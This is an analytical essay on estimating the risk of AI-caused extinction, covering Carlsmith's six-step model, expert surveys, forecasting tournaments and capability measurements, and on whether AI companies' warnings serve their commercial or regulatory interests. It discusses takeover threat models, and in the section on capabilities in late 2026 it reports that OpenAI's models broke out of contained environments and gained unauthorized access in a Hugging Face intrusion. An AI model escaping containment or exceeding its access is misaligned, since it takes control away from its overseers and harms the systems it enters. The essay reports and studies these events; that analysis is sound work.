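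We have better evidence about some parts of an extinction scenario, such as how often companies release products with known faults, how well governments cooperate, and how fast AI systems improve at particular tasks. A forecaster can therefore divide the scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each.

### Six steps to catastrophe

The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in which the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns show how the total changes if every estimate is lowered or raised by ten percentage points, with the final estimate capped at 100%.

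| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
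| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 1.6%** | **about 12.7%** |

Ten percentage points is a small disagreement on questions like these, but it changes the total by a factor of eight. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

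He also describes some ways multiplying the probabilities of several steps can mislead. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they may set the later probabilities too low. They also dislike giving any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the total. And the catastrophe could happen without one of the steps, so he treats the product as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe. As a partial check, he redid the argument in three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check isn't independent, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

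Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, objects to using a single number for each step when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. If each step's probability can vary widely, most combinations include at least one low value, which is enough to make the product small. Bates's best estimate is 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be under 3%. But an official who cares about the average result needs the average risk across all combinations, which a few very dangerous ones can pull well above the typical case.

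Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no model of this kind gives a reliable total, but the model can still show where people disagree. If recent progress convinces someone that the first two steps are certain, and they keep Carlsmith's numbers for the other four, the total rises only to about 10%. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's numbers except the third, and puts that one at 5% because they expect alignment to be fairly easy, gets about 0.6%. An official will learn more by asking which step people doubt than by asking for their totals.

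A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises another problem with these totals. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable just to have a product people will buy. Carlsmith's 5% already allows for this kind of effort. He gives a 35% chance that the fourth step fails partly because he expects smaller incidents first, and expects people to respond to them. But an official deciding on a law needs to know how likely catastrophe is with and without it. The reader's conclusion that the probabilities are useless seems too strong, since a forecaster could give both numbers, but people who publish a p(doom) hardly ever do.

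### What researchers and forecasters say

The most elaborate attempt to collect expert judgements was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, held in 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Most of the others were experts on particular risks. Participants argued in teams for months and could earn money by persuading others. The institute defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

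The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more, whereas three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the tournament's report that few participants changed their minds. They also read the forecasters' reasons and found mostly the same speculations that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

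*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, ran in late 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. They gave a median probability of 5%, and an average of about 16%, that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question set no deadline. It also covered disempowerment that people could survive, so the 5% is not an estimate of extinction alone, though newspapers often report it as one.

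The answers varied too much with the wording to reflect firm, well-founded probabilities. Some respondents, chosen at random, were asked about the same outcome when it results from people's inability to control AI. This is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so its probability cannot be higher, yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116.

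Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore such surveys. They point out that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a shared bias doesn't average out. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply. These are good reasons not to put the survey's 5% into a cost-benefit calculation. But depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even with a 15% response rate, that makes it hard to argue that only company heads and a few activists take the danger seriously.

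For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. About three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different aims would all have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Sceptics may not have considered the arguments, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them.

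The Forecasting Research Institute also started a larger panel in 2025 that repeatedly surveys several hundred experts, mostly about AI's capabilities and economic effects over the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer these short-term forecasts because we can find out who was right.

### Track records

People who can't explain a forecast may ask us to trust it because their other forecasts were good. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an ordinary track record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that showing this forecaster is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

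This shows less than it seems to, because they compare overall scores, in which rare events hardly count. We can also look at the rare events separately. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, there is already reason to seriously doubt the forecasts, since that would have only about a 5% chance of happening if they were right. Their better objection is that skill at predicting elections, or even other rare events, may not carry over to AI.

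In 2022 the tournament's participants predicted when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if we trust either group on extinction, it should be the superforecasters, because trained forecasters usually do better than specialists, but on this question they did worse. But the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about extinction, so the result doesn't show that the higher extinction estimates are right.

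Even specialists who follow AI closely have trouble forecasting its progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026 about the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the best AI system could complete half the time. The record was about five hours, and she guessed it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her guess was much too low. But the 12-hour estimate had a margin of error of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few long tasks. In November the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, not far from her original guess.

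### What the disagreement is about

If people disagreed about extinction because they had different values, better evidence would do little to resolve the disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show whose guests include many AI researchers. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and to compare optimists with pessimists. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk.

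About 40% of the basic disagreements were over what causes what, 26% over forecasts, 19% over present facts, and 11% over values. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. But LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks well-behaved AI systems can contain the bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks humanity might be unable to recover from a single failure.

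The guests on one podcast aren't a sample of all experts, and people can leave their real reasons out of an interview. But the Forecasting Research Institute came to a similar conclusion by a very different method. In 2023 it had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend about two months examining each other's arguments. At the end, the worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. The two groups understood each other well, but they mostly differed over how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an unusual claim needs.

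That supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. If two months of argument doesn't bring estimates of 20% and 0.1% any closer together, an official can't expect to settle the matter by calling more witnesses. But new evidence can eventually settle disputes about causes and forecasts.

### Hidden assumptions

Bareis and colleagues make a related complaint about the 81 academic papers they reviewed. Two of the three reviewers read each paper, looking for undefended assumptions.

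They are most troubled by the assumption that AI improves by itself. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, electricity, money and political conditions that progress depends on. They name the philosopher David Thorstad as an exception. He argues that the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence doesn't account for physical limits or the increasing resources each new discovery requires.

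Their other main charge is false precision. One paper proposes 5% as a minimum acceptable level of AI risk, and another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. They argue that a number makes its author look like an expert who can calculate the future, and that once someone claims a measure would reduce the risk by a certain percentage, readers feel they ought to adopt it.

The criticism is fair, but it also applies to reassuring numbers. One of their examples is a paper which speculates that AI built around language models could reduce the chance of existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. Their method also shows what a paper leaves out, but not whether including it would change the answer. For example, a paper might omit a shortage of chips, which might prevent superintelligence or only delay it by a few years. Several of the papers also relied on a survey that was already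 out of date. It gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, whereas researchers answering a comparable question in 2023 gave the same chance by 2047.

### What AI can do in late 2026

Many sceptics base their low estimates on the limits of existing systems. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi argued that nobody had observed any part of the intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good proposed sixty years earlier. He added that experiments in self-improvement levelled off after a cycle or two, that humans rather than AI systems had come up with every major advance in AI design, and that progress was getting more expensive. By his figures, yearly gains on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 between 2021 and 2025, while annual research spending rose to about $250 billion.

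The exam figures are poor evidence, because gains on a test marked out of 100 have to shrink as models approach full marks. Harder tests still show rapid progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report results from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, which is also what Cotra was forecasting. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

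The time-horizon measure has flaws. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier progress was less impressive than it looked, but all the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, where Fithian's correction makes little difference.

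A bigger doubt is whether success on tests carries over to real work. Companies can train models most easily on tasks that a computer can mark, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where this is possible. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. They did rate the newest models as borderline, compared with clearly inadequate a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

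OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours. METR's best result is about the same success rate on 27-hour tasks, which are roughly nine times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, and finds that extrapolations from test results are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Naam also thinks the gap is growing. Even so, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, from 23% to 46%.

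El Louadi's claim that AI doesn't help to improve AI has held up worst. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't be surprising. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. After reading the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the acceleration was five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. They now all expect that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

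Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could be read in several ways. The new forecasts rely heavily on the assessment, so they don't confirm it independently. Doubling the speed of research that people direct is also still far from doing research without people. In June METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest model, probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. The model had sometimes misread subtle instructions and chosen poor measures of success.

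*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes a sceptical argument that doesn't depend on AI being weak. It compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked because people had to reorganize them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay with AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and think it will give society time to adapt. The gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work fits this view. But hospitals and banks have reasons for delay that an AI laboratory doesn't. A laboratory can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, and people like Christiano expect the danger to begin there.

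Rapid progress mostly supports the first of Carlsmith's six steps, which can't raise his total much by itself. It could also affect the later steps by leaving people less time to notice and correct failures. The Hugging Face break-in bears on those steps more directly. In 2021 Carlsmith listed behaviour in early systems that should worry us, including breaking out of contained environments and getting unauthorized access to resources. OpenAI's models did both in 2026. His prediction could have failed, and El Louadi was still describing such misalignment as unobserved in November 2025. But Hugging Face contained the intrusion, which Carlsmith also expected of early incidents. He warned that later systems might be better at avoiding detection, so fewer incidents wouldn't necessarily mean that the problem had gone away.

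### Acting without an agreed number

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on a forum for the effective altruism movement, argues that we should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. But dismissing a forecast of 10% leaves us not knowing the risk, which is different from knowing that it is low. Suppose an official thinks the superforecasters' 0.38% and Hubinger's 10% are equally likely to be right. The official's own probability should then be the average, about 5%, which is not negligible.

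Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that a made-up number shouldn't count towards an average, but low numbers can be made up too. They write in their essay that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Another reader pointed out in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident of this. They reply, in effect, that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a respectable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

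In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio argues that people who want to build something that could endanger everyone should have to show that it is safe. He tells sceptics who think human-level AI is decades away that they can't be sure, and that laws and treaties also take many years. He also denies that the warnings depend on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

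Bengio's argument justifies preparation, but officials can't use it to decide how much to spend or whether to stop a particular project. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned and Bengio chairs, acknowledged the difficulty. Officials may adopt measures that turn out to be useless if they act early, or may be too late if they wait for proof.

Governments have often acted on dangers without an agreed probability. In 1969 NASA kept the Apollo 11 astronauts in quarantine for three weeks in case they had brought back microbes from the Moon. Hardly any scientists thought this likely, and there were no earlier cases from which to estimate the probability. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) restricted experiments that combined genes from different species, also without a figure for the risk. NASA dropped the quarantine after three landings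 had produced no sign of life, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years.

These precautions were minor compared with the dangers they guarded against, and the agencies could reverse them when they knew more. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Requiring companies to report incidents like the Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify, since it would also help against ordinary hackers. A multi-year halt to AI development would not qualify, because it might be justified if the risk is 10% and a terrible mistake if it is one in a million. People who propose a halt therefore have to defend a probability, at least roughly.

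## Whether the warnings serve those who make them

An official who can't check the argument for AI risk will want to know who is making it. Many of the most prominent warnings come from people who run, work for or own shares in companies that sell AI. Critics think the warnings benefit these companies by advertising how powerful their products are, bringing in rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and drawing scrutiny away from harm for which the companies may already be liable.

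People often make all three charges at once, but each is a separate claim about cause and effect, and they don't fit together well. A company has little reason to ask for strict rules if it wants to escape regulation, or for rules that might stop it selling its product if it wants to impress investors.

### Danger as advertising

The advertising argument assumes that investors and customers take a warning as a sign that the product is powerful, and that the company gains more from this than it loses by frightening customers, voters and regulators. It also assumes that the company issues the warnings for this reason, or at least issues more of them because of it.

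In September 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, the conservative news site The Daily Wire raised the possibility that Coxon's resignation was a stunt to make AI look more powerful by calling it dangerous. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reports that a security expert had called Anthropic's warnings about its own AI "pure hype" in July. Crilly describes Anthropic as positioning itself as the responsible alternative to OpenAI and xAI.

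The premise about power is plausible for some warnings. A company that says its model is dangerously good at finding flaws in software is also describing a product that security firms will want to buy. A reputation for caution can also attract customers. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big businesses. But a bank that picks a supplier for its caution isn't attracted by the chance that the supplier's later products will kill everyone. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is a poor way to win over a cautious customer. The Daily Wire also noticed this problem. It compared the warnings to a fast-food chain launching a burrito by describing what it will do to everyone's intestines, then used the capture argument to explain why a company would do this.

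Some investors dislike the warnings. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained on a podcast that Amodei had fuelled public hostility to AI, which fed opposition to data centres and made business harder for AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports Amodei's reply that warnings like his aren't the main cause of the hostility. Amodei called it a crisis of trust and said companies had to win the public back by delivering the benefits they promised. Kahn also reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025, partly because of demand for its coding tools. That growth gave investors a reason to want the shares that didn't depend on warnings of extinction.

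If extinction warnings sold products, we would also expect more companies to issue them. Most heads of the largest technology companies have instead played down the risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large AI models, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

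For a time Altman also moved away from warning about extinction. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction. A cynic could still say that he used the danger to attract money and idealistic staff to a young laboratory, then stopped mentioning it once he had paying customers. If so, the warnings may have worked best on recruits, and perhaps they still do. Coxon reportedly joined Anthropic because of its work on safety.

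### Rules that shut out competitors

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, made the capture argument in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him calling that fear "a weapon for lobbyists".

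The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had given a fuller version that June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea that "Baptists" and "bootleggers" often support the same rule, and illustrated it with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruinous, and bootleggers because they could profit from selling it illegally. In AI, Andreessen wrote, the bootleggers are company heads who want the government to protect a few approved suppliers from start-ups and open-source competition. On this view, most people who warn about AI could be sincere and still serve the bootleggers.

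In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

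Capture of this kind works through fixed costs. A company pays roughly the same to write a safety plan, hire an outside evaluator and employ lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, but about 0.015% of the revenue of a company that earns $65 billion. The start-up gives up or sells itself, and the large company gains market share.

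A law can prevent this by exempting small companies. The main American laws and proposals all draw such a line:

| Law or proposal | Who has to comply |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million to train |
| Anthropic's transparency proposal (July 2025) | Developers with about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending |
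| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | For the main duties, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) | Developers of models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |

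With the revenue threshold at $500 million, the same $10 million costs the smallest covered company 2% of its revenue and costs a start-up nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as companies that the June 2026 framework would cover. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption to protect start-ups and had proposed an early version of it. That version, from July 2025, set a lower threshold of $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025), but most start-ups earn less than that. The RAISE Act's fines are also small for the companies it covers. The maximum for a first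 violation is $1 million, which Anthropic, at its August 2026 pace, takes in about every eight minutes.

The exemptions weaken the capture argument but do not refute it. Many start-ups build on models that larger companies release for free, and those companies might stop releasing them if they were held responsible for what others did with them. SB 1047 raised this worry because it required developers to be able to shut a model down, and they cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also describes the complaint that a fixed computing threshold goes out of date, because routine models may one day exceed it while small, efficient models with dangerous abilities stay below it.

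Among the large companies, a law favours those that already do what it requires. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic said it already published its safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and that the law would hold every covered company to this standard. The law therefore required little new work from Anthropic and might require more from a less careful rival. Whether this counts as capture depends mostly on whether the required work is worth doing. Kahn draws a comparison with food-safety rules for restaurants, which are probably easier for large chains to follow than for small owners. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules.

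Sacks has a stronger case against licensing. He expects that if an agency had to approve models, long queues would form. A company with billions in the bank can wait longer than a new one, so delays could shut out competitors even if approval were free. This would depend on whether small developers needed approval too.

### Anthropic's draft bill

When Anthropic published its framework in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Four months later, safety advocates accused the company of proposing rules that were too weak. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

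Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the leaked bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models, but the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

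Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law on advanced AI. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, already before Congress, would override most of the same laws, but it sets standards for evaluators and makes a dangerous model easier to block.

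Anthropic (2026) had been stricter in its own framework that June. It suggested exploring licences for evaluators, and assigning highly rated ones at random so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient. It also wrote that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The two documents are closer on blocking models, since the framework listed court enforcement as one possible safeguard against abuse of power.

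Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as legislation, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, promised to revise the part on state laws, and noted that some members of Congress won't pass a bill unless it limits regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and finds it inadequate. He thinks the government must be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it, and that Anthropic seems to have put its business interests first. Amodei later said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

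Anthropic also had a recent reason to fear broad government powers. In June, the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Hashim thinks the company wrote the draft to protect itself after that restriction.

The draft is poor evidence for Sacks's version of capture. A company that wants to price out its competitors needs expensive rules, but the draft's evaluators, who would certify themselves and compete for customers, would make compliance cheap. The draft does fit the wider meaning of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, because it would have protected every leading developer from a quick shutdown. An official who adopted the draft because Anthropic's staff had won their trust by speaking frankly about extinction would have ended up with a weaker law than the FRONTIER Act.

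### What companies lobby for

The best evidence for the capture argument is Altman's suggestion to a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government license developers of the most powerful models. But if OpenAI wanted regulation to keep out competitors, it should have supported California's SB 1047 the next year. It opposed the bill, as did Google and Meta. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous."

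Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and got some of them. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this" (Campus Technology, 2024, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*). Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because of the exemption that protected small developers from regulatory capture. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

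In 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, California's AI safety bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure the law's supporters. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a safety bill, while OpenAI objected to its language on AI and asked for something closer to an Illinois bill (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and the version she agreed to that December cut the maximum to $1 million.

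Companies and their backers also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

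Most of this money and effort has gone into stopping or weakening laws about extreme risk. That doesn't fit well with a plan to use such laws against competitors, except perhaps at Anthropic. It fits better with companies wanting to sound responsible while avoiding binding rules, which is closer to the charge of deflection.

### Future danger as a way to avoid liability

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953 cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have a new tactic, which is to talk about a catastrophe that hasn't happened so that discrimination, deepfakes and false information seem minor and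 only the makers of AI seem able to control it.

The argument assumes that worry about the future displaces worry about the present. Researchers can measure whether it does. The argument also assumes that companies gain from the shift, through weaker laws or smaller damages, and that they warn partly for this reason.

Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. But the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules on AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and added duties for developers of the most capable general models. The Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses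 only in November 2025, and it presented the delay as a way to reduce bureaucracy.

He also treats the people who warned in 2023 as a single group. Musk signed the March letter that asked for a pause and announced his own AI company less than four months later, which does look cynical. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign that letter.

The strategy could backfire in court. Tobacco companies denied the danger partly because people can more easily sue a manufacturer that knew its product was harmful and sold it anyway. A warning about extinction is no defence against a parent's claim that a chatbot harmed a child, and the parent's lawyer may even quote the warning.

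A more modest version of the charge is plausible. Vague future dangers suit a company better than specific present ones, because they lead to summits and voluntary commitments rather than compensation. Officials can check whether a company opposes rules on present harm while warning about the future. Anthropic's draft bill, despite its faults, left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

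### Cheap and costly statements

Nobody can see what an executive really believes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, at least shows which evidence to look for. Call a speaker sincere if they believe the danger is serious, and cynical if they don't but find it useful to say so. Then

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that a sincere speaker would do this ÷ chance that a cynical speaker would)

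Suppose an official thinks a company head is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If 80% of sincere heads and 60% of cynical ones would sign a one-sentence statement about extinction, a signature changes the odds of sincerity from 1:1 to 4:3, which raises the probability from 50% to only 57%. Now suppose the official starts with the same even odds for an employee, and that 10% of sincere employees and 1% of cynical ones would resign and give up valuable shares to warn the public. A resignation changes the odds to 10:1, or 91%. It is strong evidence even though most sincere employees would never resign, because cynical ones are much less likely to.

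Most of what company heads say doesn't show whether they are sincere, because a cynical executive would have reason to say it too. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published five principles for AI legislation and wrote that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democrats were about to take control of Congress and seemed likely to write a law, which both a sincere executive and a cynical one would have wanted to influence.

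Coxon's resignation cost him more. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested (become his to keep), and that he said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. The Daily Wire objects that nobody knows what shares he holds in OpenAI. But he was calling for measures as drastic as a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably hurt OpenAI's value too. Still, his post passed 150 million views, and that fame could help him find other work.

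Kokotajlo's case is clearer. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand after it became public and let departing staff keep their shares, but he couldn't have counted on that. Hubinger and Marks took a smaller risk when they embarrassed their employer shortly before its share sale, and they kept their jobs.

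Other people who gave the warning had no company to promote. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines eventually to take control. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, half a century before OpenAI existed. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made their careers in universities. Academics can want attention and grants, but they don't get rich when Anthropic's valuation rises. So the companies didn't invent the idea. They could still have found it useful and taken it up for that reason, as Andreessen's bootleggers did, even though others held it sincerely.

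### Why motive doesn't settle the question

Proof that people warn about AI out of self-interest would not show that AI is safe. The H1N1 pandemic was real even though some of the experts behind the WHO's guidance had taken money from drug companies.

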